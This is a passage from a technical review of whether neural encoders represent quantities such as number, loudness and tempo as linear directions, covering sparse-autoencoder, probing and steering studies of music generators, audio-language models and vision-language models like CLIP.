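A magnitude direction should take the encoder not only from two to three but also from three to four and from seven to eight, which a direction specific to the digit 3 would not do. Probes for ordered attributes come closer to testing a whole scale. In earlier work, *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025), the same team found that linear formulas could read many such attributes from popular image encoders. Sonthalia and colleagues note that this kind of work treats linearity as a single property of the whole representation, so it can miss differences between kinds of picture.

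### Why text can look more unified than images

The contrast between an R² of 0.998 for numbers in text and 46.9 per cent for two and three in images is due in large part to differences in method. Yuchi and colleagues got the high figure by fitting one probe on both notations at once. When a probe was fitted on one notation at a time, as in the image study, the number direction in text looked fragmented too. A probe fitted on dots, fingers, digits and spheres together might well read number from all four in the supervised transformer, because it could combine four separate directions into one reading vector. Running both tests on both kinds of model would show how much of the contrast is real.

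There is also reason to expect a real difference between text and images, because "three fingers" and "the digit three" contain the same word, which a language model can use to connect them. An encoder trained only on images has no shared word to connect pictures of the two. Captions could provide one, which would explain why CLIP and SigLIP do better than the supervised transformer. But these encoders also differ in their training images, and DINOv3, which learned from images without captions, had significant matches for some combinations of pictures. Retraining one encoder on the same images with and without number words in the captions would separate the effect of those words from that of the images.

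These results limit how much agreement we can expect between modalities. If CLIP's number directions for dots and fingers have a cosine of only about 0.15, a cosine of 0.15 between its directions for text and dots would be no worse than the agreement between two kinds of picture. Experimenters therefore need to measure agreement within each modality first, using several kinds of sentence and several kinds of picture. Otherwise they could attribute a mismatch to the change from text to images when dots and fingers already differ as much.

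## Magnitude directions in models of music

In text, a direction for number often works for one notation and fails for another, and the same happens in image encoders with dots and fingers. Recordings of music contain no numerals, so a music model has to learn quantities such as loudness and tempo from the sound. The evidence for a tempo direction is good on synthetic clips but weak on real music. Researchers have shown that a linear formula can recover loudness from some models' internal representations, but not that loudness varies along one direction.

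### Musical quantities and what changes with them

| Quantity | What increases | What often changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | perceived strength of the sound | tone colour, number of instruments |
| Tempo | beats per minute | notes per second |
| Note density | notes per second | tempo, loudness |
| Duration | length of a note or rest | total energy, notes per second |
| Interval size | distance in pitch between two notes | pitch of the higher note |
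| Crescendo | loudness over the course of a passage | average loudness, tone colour |

Tempo and note density are easy to confuse. Music at 60 beats per minute with four notes per beat has as many notes per second as music at 120 beats per minute with two.

Pitch is a "what kind" dimension, as Stevens argued, but the distance between two pitches is an amount. For example, an octave is larger than a third anywhere on the keyboard. *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (2026) reports that two music generators arrange pitches in a helix, where notes climb along an axis and return to the same side with every octave. Position along this axis could serve as the pitch control suggested earlier when testing a supposed loudness direction.

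A crescendo is harder to study because many experiments average a model's vectors over the whole clip. If the loudness at four moments is 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average is 2.5, the same as for the reverse order, a diminuendo. Averaged vectors can therefore distinguish the two only if each moment's vector also contains information about other moments.

### Signal level and force of playing

*SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of audio-language models, treats loudness and force of playing as separate quantities. It measures loudness on a broadcasting scale that weights frequencies to approximate human hearing. It calls force "velocity", a term from MIDI, the standard digital format for notes, where velocity runs from 1 to 127. Striking a piano key harder makes the note louder and also puts more of its energy at high frequencies, which makes it sound brighter.

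An experimenter could separate signal level from played dynamics by turning up a recording of a softly played chord and turning down one of the same chord played forcefully. A direction for signal level should then rank the softly played chord higher, while a direction for played dynamics should rank it lower.

Symbolic music models receive written notes rather than audio. Some notation includes velocity, a number for how hard each note is played, but the models still get no information about playback volume. When the notation includes only pitches and durations, the only information about loudness is what the notes imply. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (2026) studies harmony in symbolic models using minimal edits of real chorales. The same method would suit dynamics, using two copies of a chorale that differ only in velocity.

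Audio models can also lose loudness before training begins. Some developers normalize their recordings, which means rescaling each clip to a common level. A simple version multiplies every sample x of the waveform by a constant:

x′ = x × (target level / level of the clip)

Suppose two copies of a passage have levels of 0.05 and 0.20, and the target is 0.10. Normalization doubles the first and halves the second, which makes the copies identical. No probe or sparse autoencoder could then recover the original difference in level.

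Rescaling a whole clip to a standard volume removes differences in overall loudness between clips but preserves tone colour. It also preserves a crescendo within the clip, because multiplying everything by one constant leaves the ratio between the quiet and loud parts unchanged. If the software instead rescales each short stretch separately, the crescendo disappears too. Failing to find a loudness direction is therefore uninformative until the researchers have checked how the model's inputs were prepared.

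### Sparse autoencoder features in MusicGen

Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) carried out the largest search for features in a music generator, in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*. They studied two sizes of MusicGen, a transformer that generates music as a sequence of tokens, each covering about 20 milliseconds. They ran about 160,000 clips, most of them about ten seconds long, through the models without text prompts. In the large model, they recorded the 2,048-dimensional vectors at layers 2, 12, 24, 36 and 46.

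They then trained Top-K SAEs with 32 or 100 latents active at a time. Each SAE had 4 or 32 times as many latents as the vector had entries, up to 65,536. Because 20 milliseconds of sound is too short to interpret, they averaged each latent's activation over a whole clip and ranked the clips by this average.

Before labelling the latents, Singh and colleagues discarded those that were active in more than 25 per cent of clips or in fewer than 1 per cent. This left 4,697 latents, 4,527 of them in the large model. Half of the total came from a single SAE at layer 2. The filter makes sense for finding specific concepts such as an instrument, but it may have removed the latents that matter for magnitude. Nearly all music has some loudness and some tempo, so a latent that rises steadily with either would be active in most clips. A latent that responds only to very loud music could pass the filter,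 but it would cover only one end of the scale.

For each remaining feature, they collected the ten clips with the highest average activation and used them to label the feature in two ways. Gemini Flash 1.5, a multimodal language model, generated a description from the clips. Its instructions gave examples of genres, instruments, production techniques and musical ideas such as a drum solo, but none of loudness or tempo. Audio classifiers supplied tags for genre, mood, instruments and other general properties. CLAP, the sound-text model introduced earlier, scored how well each label fitted the clips. People who chose among the candidate labels were more confident in the classifiers' tags (3.96 out of 5) than in Gemini's descriptions (3.19).

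Most of the features that Singh and colleagues describe respond to kinds of music or sound, such as taiko drums, hardstyle techno, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. None of them is a feature for loudness or tempo. The closest to a magnitude feature is "Single Instrument, Single Note", which responds to sustained single notes on various instruments. It could mark the low end of note density, but testing this would require its activations on music with two, four and eight notes per second. Another feature responds to a style of pop piano with rigid timing and compressed dynamics, so its label combines a small range of loudness with several other properties. The top ten clips alone cannot show whether either feature's activation changes gradually with a quantity.

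Steering used the decoder direction d of one latent:

x′ = x + αβd

Here β is the latent's highest activation on its top clips, and α is the steering strength. Singh and colleagues generated music from the prompt "Simple melody" with α at 0 and at 1, then used CLAP to check whether steering made the output more similar to the feature's top clips. Similarity increased for 268 of the 1,071 features they tested (25 per cent), and the share ranged from 15 to 35 per cent between SAEs. They did not include a random direction as a control in this comparison.

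The listening test did include a control steered in a random direction. Ten people each heard ten sets of three clips, one steered toward a target feature, one unsteered and one control, and chose the clip that best matched an example of the feature. They chose the clip steered toward the feature 66 times out of 100, and the other two 17 times each. The features came from the 50 that had responded best to steering, so the result shows that some features can be steered, not that most can. The experiment also used only one steering strength above zero, so it couldn't show whether stronger steering produces more of a feature.

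### Loudness in compressed audio

In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) looked for loudness directly instead of waiting to see whether it appeared among an SAE's features. They used three audio autoencoders, which are networks that compress sound into short vectors and rebuild the sound from them. Music generators often produce these compressed vectors rather than raw audio. The three were EnCodec, WavTokenizer and the autoencoder used by DiffRhythm, which generates whole songs from text.

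Paek and colleagues trained SAEs on the compressed vectors of about 31 hours of chorales, singing, drums, guitar and piano. They measured the sound's pitch, amplitude and energy-weighted average frequency at each moment; the last roughly measures how bright the timbre is. They divided pitch into 66 classes and the other two into 20 equal steps each. A linear classifier then predicted the class from the SAE's activations f, giving each class k a score of wₖ·f + bₖ and choosing the highest.

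| Property | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 0.75 to 0.87 |
| Loudness, EnCodec | 20 | 0.56 to 0.63 |
| Loudness, the other two | 20 | 0.17 to 0.49 |
| Timbre | 20 | 0.17 to 0.46 |

The loudness scores may understate what the vectors contain. A classifier whose predictions are always one step too high has zero accuracy, even though it ranks the sounds correctly. The SAE also rescales its activations to a constant overall size before they reach the classifier. If louder sounds made all the activations proportionally larger, this step would remove the difference.

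The classifier has 20 separate weight vectors for loudness, so even high accuracy would not establish a single loudness direction. One direction would be enough, though. Suppose a reading vector u gives the loudness s = u·f in steps. The classifier could give class k the score

ks − k²/2,

which is highest for the class closest to s. At s = 7.2, for example, class 7 scores 25.9 and class 8 scores 25.6. All 20 weight vectors would then be multiples of u. Paek and colleagues do not report whether their weight vectors line up in this way, but anyone with the trained classifiers could check.

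To change a sound, they added a multiple of one class's weight vector to the SAE's activations, rescaled them, and decoded the result back to audio. In their main example, a chorale encoded by EnCodec, they did this separately for the pitch C5, a bright timbre class and a quiet loudness class, at strengths of 1, 10, 20 and 30. As the strength grew, the targeted property changed and the other two stayed largely the same. The evidence is plots and audio samples. A measurement over many recordings would show how reliably loudness can change without timbre.

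Paek and colleagues also tracked the three properties while DiffRhythm generated music, which it does by refining noise in 32 steps. For 500 prompts, they applied their classifiers at every step and calculated how far each property had moved from its starting distribution towards its final one. Pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by timbre, while loudness was still changing at the end. They interpret this as the model fixing the notes before the dynamics. However, the classifiers were trained on finished audio, not the partly refined audio at intermediate steps, and DiffRhythm's loudness classifier was much less accurate than its pitch classifier, so measurement error could explain part of this order.

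Generators may also need a less fine scale of loudness than musicians do. *MADlibs* (2026) compares the output of three generators with a collection of real recordings and interprets the generated dynamics as more uniform and less dependent on context. Some of the real recordings varied more in level than any of the generated music, except for some pieces that MusicGen-Large produced from blank prompts.

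### A direction for tempo

Tempo has the clearest evidence of any musical quantity, mainly from Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues' *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025). They used SynTheory, a dataset of synthetic clips labelled with properties such as tempo, notes and intervals. They averaged MusicGen-Large's vectors over each clip and fitted probes at all 48 layers. A linear probe predicted tempo with an R² of 0.972, and their own non-linear method reached 0.985.

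Their method also produces a direction for steering. After fitting a predictor, it calculates the gradient gᵢ for each clip i, which gives the direction in which a small change to the vector would raise the prediction fastest. It then averages the products of these gradients over n clips:

M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The predictions are most sensitive, on average, to changes along the leading eigenvector of M. If the predictor is linear, with weights w, every gradient equals w and the method returns the probe's direction. The result is therefore a reading vector, and Zhao and colleagues use it as a writing vector by adding it to the model's internal vectors. Reading and writing vectors can differ, as the elephant and mouse example showed, so successful steering is informative.

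They steered towards slower and faster music at four strengths each, and counted note onsets per second, giving more weight to stronger onsets.

| Method | Slow, strength 0.60 | Slow, 0.15 | Fast, 0.15 | Fast, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 18.7 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 31.7 |
| Prompt and steering | 15.2 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 32.5 |
| Prompt only | 25.0 | | 30.6 | |

Steering slowed the music more than it sped it up. Individual clips varied widely, and the rank correlation between steering strength and onset rate was only 0.28, or 0.43 with a matching prompt. Strong steering moved the output further from the generator's normal music. Twelve listeners rated the clips for quality and for how well they followed the intended control. They gave steered tempo clips about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 56 for unsteered ones.

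The direction could represent tempo or note density, since adding notes within each beat also raises the onset rate. Zhao and colleagues used onset rate because software for detecting beats per minute poorly distinguished "fast" from "slow" output. They could separate the two explanations by comparing clips with the same tempo but different numbers of notes per beat.

Tempo probes did much worse on real music. When Zhao and colleagues fitted new probes to MusicBench, a collection of real recordings, the normalized squared error was 0.862. Always guessing the average tempo would give about 1, so the probe explained roughly 14 per cent of the variance. As with numbers in scientific papers, probing was nearly perfect on simple inputs but less accurate on varied ones, even with a newly fitted probe.

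Interval size is a quantity, but SynTheory labels it as 12 separate categories. The linear probe identified the interval with 61.8 per cent accuracy, and the non-linear method with 97.5 per cent. The vectors clearly contain the interval, but in this test, mistaking seven semitones for eight counts as the same error as mistaking seven for one. A probe that predicts the number of semitones would show whether intervals are ordered by size in the vectors.

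How accurately tempo can be predicted from a model's embeddings also depends on the model. *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation* (2026) examines systems that divide music into an embedding for timbre and one for structure. The squared error for tempo was 0.187 with the structure embedding of one system, TS-DSAE, and 0.496 with that of another, SS-VQ-VAE, although SS-VQ-VAE did better on notes and chords. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) reports steering nine musical features, including tempo, in both directions in another generator, ACE-Step.

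### What audio-language models can report

An audio-language model can answer questions about a sound, so researchers can compare the information in its audio encoder with the whole model's answers. Sun and colleagues tested 36 of these models on 12 properties of sound, using differences large enough to be obvious to people. Human listeners averaged 91 per cent accuracy, and the best model, Qwen3-Omni, reached 72 per cent. Half of the models were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

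Some questions were about a single clip, such as whether it was loud or quiet, and others required comparing two sounds separated by a short silence. The researchers also trained probes on the encoders' outputs. The table shows the results for Qwen3-Omni.

| Quantity | One clip: probe (%) | One clip: model (%) | Two sounds: probe (%) | Two sounds: model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 88 | 70 | 60 | 80 |
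| Force of playing | 70 | 49 | 50 | 64 |
| Duration | 94 | 80 | 50 | 73 |
| Tempo | 58 | 64 | 52 | 66 |

Each probe had only 50 test questions, so a score of 60 per cent could easily come from guessing. The loudness and duration scores for single clips are well above that level. In Step-Audio 2 mini, another of the models, the loudness probe scored 76 per cent on single clips, while the full model scored 41 per cent. Sun and colleagues conclude that the encoders capture these properties and that most models lose or misread them later.

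The probes had an advantage on single clips because they had learned the test's cutoff between loud and quiet from their training examples. They may have done poorly on pairs because they received an average over time, which can lose the order of the two sounds, as with the crescendo and diminuendo. The language model can use the two parts separately, which may be why Qwen3-Omni did better than its probe on every pair in the table.

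Tests of pitch show in more detail how identifying a sound differs from judging an amount. *PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five audio-language models on 28 tasks. The best, Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus, averaged 53.9 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 19.8. Two specialized pitch-detection programs averaged 73.2 and 75.2.

Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus named isolated pitches correctly 91.6 per cent of the time and scored 86.5 per cent at listing the notes of a sequence in order. But it gave the size and direction of the interval between two notes correctly only 15.7 per cent of the time, and ranked sets of pitches correctly only 20 per cent of the time. The model evidently has enough information to name the notes but seldom uses it to work out the distance between them correctly. On the same recordings, it scored 74.0 per cent when asked to answer with note names such as F#4,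 and 33.8 per cent when asked to answer in hertz. This would fit a representation closer to a set of named categories than to a numerical scale, although the model may just have been trained more on note names.

Loudness and duration affected how accurately the models recognized pitch. Turning the recordings down by 30 decibels reduced the accuracy of the smaller model, Qwen-3.5 Omni Flash, from 71.4 to 47.6 per cent, but that of the larger one only from 90.5 to 85.7. Audio Flamingo Next was most accurate on four-second notes, at 59.5 per cent, and fell to 19.0 per cent on one-second notes. Its training data included a collection of four-second notes, so Liessens Dujardin and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognize pitch mainly at that length. A probe for pitch or loudness fitted on clips of one length could also be less accurate at other lengths.

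A wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks information about a quantity. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 7.1 per cent of pitches when asked an open question, but 58.7 per cent when given five options. Guessing would get about 20 per cent right with a single answer, and somewhat more here because PitchBench counted a recording as correct if any of three notations was right. Even so, the increase suggests that the model had partial information that it could not express as an exact pitch.

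### The missing comparison with text and images

None of the three studies that looked for directions in detail compared a musical quantity with the same quantity in text or images. Singh and colleagues left text prompts for future work, Paek and colleagues worked only with audio, and Zhao and colleagues derived their tempo direction from audio clips. So we don't know from these experiments whether the word "fast" and a fast recording shift MusicGen's vectors in the same direction.

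MusicGen would be convenient for testing whether text and audio share a direction for tempo, because its prompts and its audio affect the same internal vectors. An experimenter could run one recording through the model twice, with the prompts "fast tempo" and "slow tempo", and subtract the resulting vectors. Since the audio is identical, the difference must come from the words. Averaging this difference over many recordings would give a text direction, which could be compared with the difference between the vectors for fast and slow recordings at the same layer. Pairs of prompts unrelated to tempo, such as "piano" and "guitar", would provide a baseline for the cosine similarity between the text and audio directions.

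Zhao and colleagues found that combining a prompt with steering gave a wider range of onset rates than either did alone. This could happen if the prompt and the steering push along the same direction, or if they push along two different directions, both of which later layers use to set the tempo.

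## Shared directions in models that match text with images or sound

CLIP and CLAP are obvious places to look for directions shared between modalities, because they are trained to map text and another modality into one space. Researchers have found many concepts that are represented in both modalities, but they disagree about whether each concept has one shared direction or a separate direction in each modality. Nearly all the evidence concerns objects and scenes, so most of it is only indirectly relevant to magnitude.

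### Multimodal neurons

In early work on single neurons, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) described neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in very different forms. The best known responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared these neurons to cells in the human brain that respond to a famous person's photograph, portrait and written name. They inferred that CLIP groups images by meaning as well as by appearance. Writing in a picture could also override the object shown. For example, CLIP labelled an apple with a paper note reading "iPod" on it as an iPod.

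These neurons are all in CLIP's image encoder, which receives words only as pictures of writing. They link different kinds of picture, as a number direction shared by images of raised fingers and handwritten digits would. They don't show that the image encoder and the text encoder represent spiders in the same way. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) also cites Goh and colleagues for the finding that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which is one reason later studies used sparse autoencoders instead of individual neurons.

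### Why a modality gap remains

CLIP can only match pictures with their captions if the same content affects the two embeddings in related ways. If a giraffe raised one coordinate in the image embedding and an unrelated one in the text embedding, a picture of a giraffe would score no better with "a giraffe" than with "a bus". Training CLIP to match pictures with captions therefore creates the common space. However, the objective never compares two pictures or two captions, so it doesn't require pictures and captions to be in the same region.

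Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, illustrate this with a sketch of a three-dimensional space, to which we can add numbers. Suppose every picture has a 1 in the first coordinate, every caption has a 1 in the second, and giraffes add 1 to the third. The embeddings are then:

| | With a giraffe | Without a giraffe |
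|---|---|---|
| Picture | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Caption | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |

The giraffe picture has a cosine of 0.5 with its own caption and 0 with the other caption, so CLIP would match it correctly. But its cosine with the other picture is 0.71, so it is closer to a picture of something else than to its own caption. Real embeddings show the same pattern. In all four models that Papadimitriou and colleagues studied, embeddings of the same modality were fairly close together, while image and text embeddings were on average almost at right angles to each other.

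*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* reviews earlier explanations of the gap between image and text embeddings, including encoders that confine their embeddings to a narrow cone, the behavior of the training objective, and captions that don't fit their pictures. Several teams tried to close the gap by shifting the image embeddings so that both sets had the same average, but this usually made matching worse. The two sets also kept different shapes after the shift, because pictures and captions each contain information the other lacks.

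Two modalities can share feature directions even if there is a modality gap between them. In the giraffe example, pictures and captions are far apart, but adding a giraffe moves both in the same direction, (0, 0, 1).

### Latents that respond to one modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on 600,000 image and text embeddings from each of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The embeddings came from COCO, a collection of photographs with several human-written captions each. A typical SAE had 4,096 latents, of which about five were active on each input. For every latent, they calculated a modality score:

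modality score = average activation on images / (average on images + average on text)

A latent that responds only to images scores 1, one that responds only to text scores 0, and one that responds equally to both scores 0.5. In all four models, most latents scored close to 0 or 1, and almost all of the most active latents scored at the extremes. With this modality split, an SAE trained on CLIP would typically have one latent for giraffes in pictures and another for giraffes in captions.

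These latents may be active in only one modality because they point towards the image region or the text region. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by using each latent's direction to classify embeddings as image or text. Many directions did so very accurately, but a substantial number did little better than guessing, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. The latents in this second group are active in only one modality even though their directions barely separate images from text.

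Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's cutoff. Suppose a latent scores 0.55 on giraffe captions and 0.45 on giraffe pictures, and needs at least 0.50 to be among the few that stay active. It will be active on the captions and never on the pictures, although the two scores are nearly equal. Anyone who looked only at the SAE's activations would conclude that the direction belongs to text. This would be especially misleading for a quantity, since a small difference between modalities could leave the latent inactive across the whole lower part of the scale in one of them.

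To find latents that correspond across the split, Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the Bridge Score. For an image latent i and a text latent j, with directions dᵢ and dⱼ, it is

Bᵢⱼ = (average of zᵢ × zⱼ over matched pairs) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ).

The score is high only if the two latents are active on matching pictures and captions and also point in similar directions. Two latents that always activate together still score zero if their directions are at right angles. The score also favours latents that are active often. If two latents are both active at 1 on every picture-caption pair, the average product of their activations is 1. If they are both active at 3 on one pair in a hundred and inactive on the rest, the average is only 0.09, even though they always activate together.

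One SigLIP latent, labeled "Many things" by the researchers, comes close to representing a quantity. It responds to pictures of many disorganized objects. The text latents with the highest Bridge Scores to it respond to captions about a large group of vases, several sandwiches, a row of briefcases and a line of elephants. These captions have no object in common, so Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that SigLIP has learned a cross-modal representation of "several".

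That would be a case of sharing within one quantity, but the evidence is a handful of selected examples. They don't show whether the latents become more active as the number of objects rises from five to ten to twenty. The image latent could also be responding to clutter, and the text latents to plural nouns or to words for groups. A better test would use pictures of 2 to 20 identical objects in neat rows, with captions that differ only in the number.

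### Two directions for one concept

The Bridge Score combines co-activation with direction. Lee and colleagues measured the two separately, using the co-activation method described earlier. They used one SAE for COCO's images and another for its captions, so image and text concepts did not have to share one set of latents. Each SAE had 8,192 latents, with eight active at a time.

Correlating every image latent with every text latent gave up to 67 million correlations. If concepts had the same direction in both modalities, highly correlated pairs would have cosine distances (1 minus the cosine) near 0.

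In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, pairs with higher correlations tended to be closer together, but even pairs with correlations above 0.8 typically had distances well above zero. The larger versions of the four models gave the same result. The baseball latents described earlier, with a correlation of 0.67, had a distance of 0.42, and a pair for police officers had a distance of 0.50. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

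The two baseball directions are better described as "related but different" than as "shared" or "separate". Their cosine in CLIP's 512-dimensional space is 0.58, which is about 13 standard deviations above chance and corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees.

The result has two weaknesses. First, only eight latents are active per embedding, so each has to represent much of the content. The image latent for baseball may include grass and uniforms, while the text latent may include the vocabulary of sports reports. The two would then be active on the same pairs without representing exactly the same thing. Second, Lee and colleagues don't report how far apart the directions would be for two SAEs trained on the same images. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that retraining an SAE from a different random start changes its rarely used latents a lot, though it hardly changes the common ones.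 Some of the distance between modalities could therefore come from training two separate SAEs rather than from the modalities themselves.

Lee and colleagues also offer a possible cause. Frequently active concepts contribute more than rare ones to the similarity between matched embeddings, so training should align them better. Researchers could test this by comparing how often each concept appears in captions with the distance between its two directions.

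### Co-activation without a common space

Latents in two encoders can be active together even if the encoders have never shared a space. Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, trained separate SAEs on 21 encoders. For each latent in one encoder, they found the highest correlation with any latent in another, then averaged these correlations, giving more weight to latents with more total activity. They recorded the latents' scores before applying the SAE's cutoff, so the near-miss effect in the giraffe example can't explain their results.

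The table gives the averages on COCO for the last layers of three pairs of encoders. DINOv2 was trained only on images, and BERT only on text.

| Image encoder and text encoder | From image latents to text | From text latents to image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's two encoders | 0.220 | 0.255 |
| SigLIP2's two encoders | 0.153 | 0.062 |
| DINOv2 and BERT | 0.216 | 0.136 |

SigLIP2's image and text encoders were trained to match each other, but their latents corresponded less well than those of DINOv2 and BERT, which were trained separately. Much of the co-activation must therefore arise because a picture and its caption describe the same scene. A correlation between "large" latents in two encoders would be weak evidence that training them to match had given the model a common code for size.

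Captions seem to change what an image encoder represents. Cornet and colleagues looked for CLIP latents that had counterparts in other caption-trained image encoders but not in encoders trained without captions. Some responded to children in particular situations, such as brushing their teeth, and each was specific to an age range. Age is a quantity, but separate latents for different age ranges are not a single direction along which age increases. Captions may have helped CLIP divide age into categories.

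### Why reconstruction favours a split

Lee and colleagues prove that an SAE's ordinary training is enough to produce a modality split when a concept has two directions. Take the earlier example in which text encodes size along (1, 0) and images encode it along (0.6, 0.8), leaving out the unused third coordinate. Their cosine, ρ, is 0.6. An SAE with one latent for each direction can reconstruct both perfectly. If it has only one latent for size, the best direction for that latent lies halfway between them, at about (0.894, 0.447). It then captures 80 per cent of the squared length of each and loses the other 20 per cent. The general formula for the loss is

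(1 − ρ) / 2,

multiplied by the average squared activation. For the baseball directions this would be 21 per cent. With at least two latents available for every concept, training therefore has a reason to keep the directions apart and no reason to combine them.

The same argument shows that a split doesn't prove the directions differ. If ρ were 1, one latent would reconstruct the concept perfectly, but so would two identical latents, one for images and one for text, and the reconstruction loss alone would not penalize the duplicate.

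SAEs with too few latents have the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues show that such an SAE has to represent some distinct directions with a single latent, and that it tends to combine those separated by the smallest angles, regardless of meaning. Suppose "large" in text has a cosine of 0.6 with "large" in images but 0.9 with "tall" in text. The SAE would tend to merge "large" and "tall" within text before merging the two versions of "large". Even an SAE with many latents can have too few active ones, because some never become active. A latent that responds to both modalities may therefore combine two distinct directions that are close together.

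### Training an SAE to share latents

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* takes the opposite view, that many concepts really are shared and an ordinary SAE fails to find them. To favour concepts that meet its criterion of equal average squared activation in both modalities (the equal-energy assumption), the paper adds a small reward to the SAE's training:

loss = reconstruction loss − β × (average cosine between the activations of matched inputs)

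β is set to about 0.0001 so that the reward affects the choice between solutions that reconstruct the embeddings almost equally well. The paper tested this on a million embeddings from each of six models. In CLIP, the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed fell only from 85.9 to 83.7 per cent, and in SigLIP2 it hardly changed.

The gain in shared structure varied more. For matching pictures and captions, the paper measures the ratio of similarity from latents active in both modalities to similarity from latents active in only one. In CLIP this ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.23. The paper describes the improvement as more than tenfold across models, but its table shows a gain that large only for CLIP. In SigLIP, for example, the ratio rose from 1.37 to 2.18. The training also accounts for part of the increase, since it rewards activity on the same latents.

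Removing latents provides a more independent test. When the researchers deleted every one-modality latent, the image and text embeddings nearly merged into one region. The paper's measure of lost retrieval performance was at most 0.021 in five of the six models, and 0.125 in CLIP. This suggests that the shared latents contain most of what the models need to match pictures with captions. The deleted latents often represented things such as poor cropping in images or patterns of names in text. On this account, the links the Bridge Score identifies between one-modality latents are largely a product of ordinary SAE training.

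Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, use a different penalty. For the activations zᵢ on a picture and wᵢ on its caption, they add up

√(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

over all latents. If the picture activates a latent at 3 and the caption activates the same latent at 4, the penalty is 5. If they activate different latents, it is 3 + 4 = 7. The penalty therefore makes it cheaper to use the same latent. During training, they also hide a random set of latents from both members of a pair, so that both have to choose from the same remaining ones.

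They tried this on CLIP and on a version of CLAP adapted to music, and say they were the first to apply SAEs to a joint space for audio and text. They classified images and recordings by comparing the SAE activations of each with those of written labels. This only works if images and recordings activate some of the same latents as text.

| Task | Ordinary SAE | Group-sparse SAE with hiding | Original embeddings |
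|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: ten kinds of object | 0.657 | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| CLIP: 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) | 0.303 | 0.373 | 0.686 |
| CLAP: musical genre | 0.376 | 0.672 | 0.710 |
| CLAP: instrument | 0.265 | 0.354 | 0.339 |

In CLAP, the group-sparse SAE recovered most of the accuracy that the ordinary SAE lost on genre, and it slightly exceeded the accuracy of the original embeddings on instruments. Both tasks test categories, and a latent could respond to both the word "violin" and the sound of one even if CLAP had no shared direction for loudness or tempo. The same dictionary would be a good starting point for studying loudness and tempo. For example, a study could check whether any latent's activation increases with both the tempo of recordings and the tempo given in captions.

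A split also makes directions harder to label. Kaushik and colleagues fitted a probe for blonde hair to CLIP's image embeddings, found the SAE directions that contributed most to it, and named each after the closest word or phrase in CLIP's space. The group-sparse SAE's list was mostly about blonde people, while the ordinary SAE's list included "cactus" and "heron". A researcher who labelled a size probe this way could easily get a misleading name.

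Kaushik and colleagues also prove that whenever a split dictionary exists for a set of aligned pairs, a dictionary with shared latents exists too. But the theorem allows as many extra latents as there are pairs, so each shared latent could represent only what one photograph has in common with its caption, rather than a general concept such as "large".

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' method, SPARC, requires encoders to share latents. It processes CLIP's image embedding, CLIP's text embedding and a DINO image embedding together. For each latent, it adds up the scores from the three encoders, then keeps the latents with the highest totals, so every encoder has to use the same ones. It also trains the activations from each encoder to reconstruct the embeddings of the others.

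For each latent, they compared the labels of the 50 images that activated it most through each encoder. The average overlap was 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for an earlier method. Forcing the encoders to select the same latents gave 0.73, even without training them to reconstruct one another. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the method itself, because a latent can be active for a caption due to its scores for the picture. The method also increased reconstruction error within CLIP. For text, the share of variance reconstructed was 0.73, compared with 0.87 when each encoder selected its own latents.

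SPARC does not show that encoders share directions, because each encoder has its own decoder. Latent 279, which responds to cats, therefore has a different direction in each encoder, and CLIP and DINO have no common space in which to compare those directions.

### What agreement costs

Lee and colleagues compared their own method with the two alignment penalties. Their method trains separate SAEs for images and text, then renumbers the text latents to maximize the total correlation between latents with the same number. Renumbering doesn't change any directions, so it doesn't affect reconstruction. All versions used CLIP and had the same total number of parameters.

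| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1 | 15.7 |
| One SAE with the equal-energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7 | 13.0 |
| One SAE with the group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0 | 25.1 |

The group-sparse penalty raised reconstruction error by about 17 per cent, as we would expect if it merged directions that differ. It also gave the best ImageNet accuracy, by a small margin. The equal-energy penalty barely changed reconstruction error and did not help with matching. This poor result may not apply to the original version, because Lee and colleagues added the penalty to a Top-K SAE, whereas its inventors used an SAE that chooses latents one at a time, each fitting what the previous ones left over.

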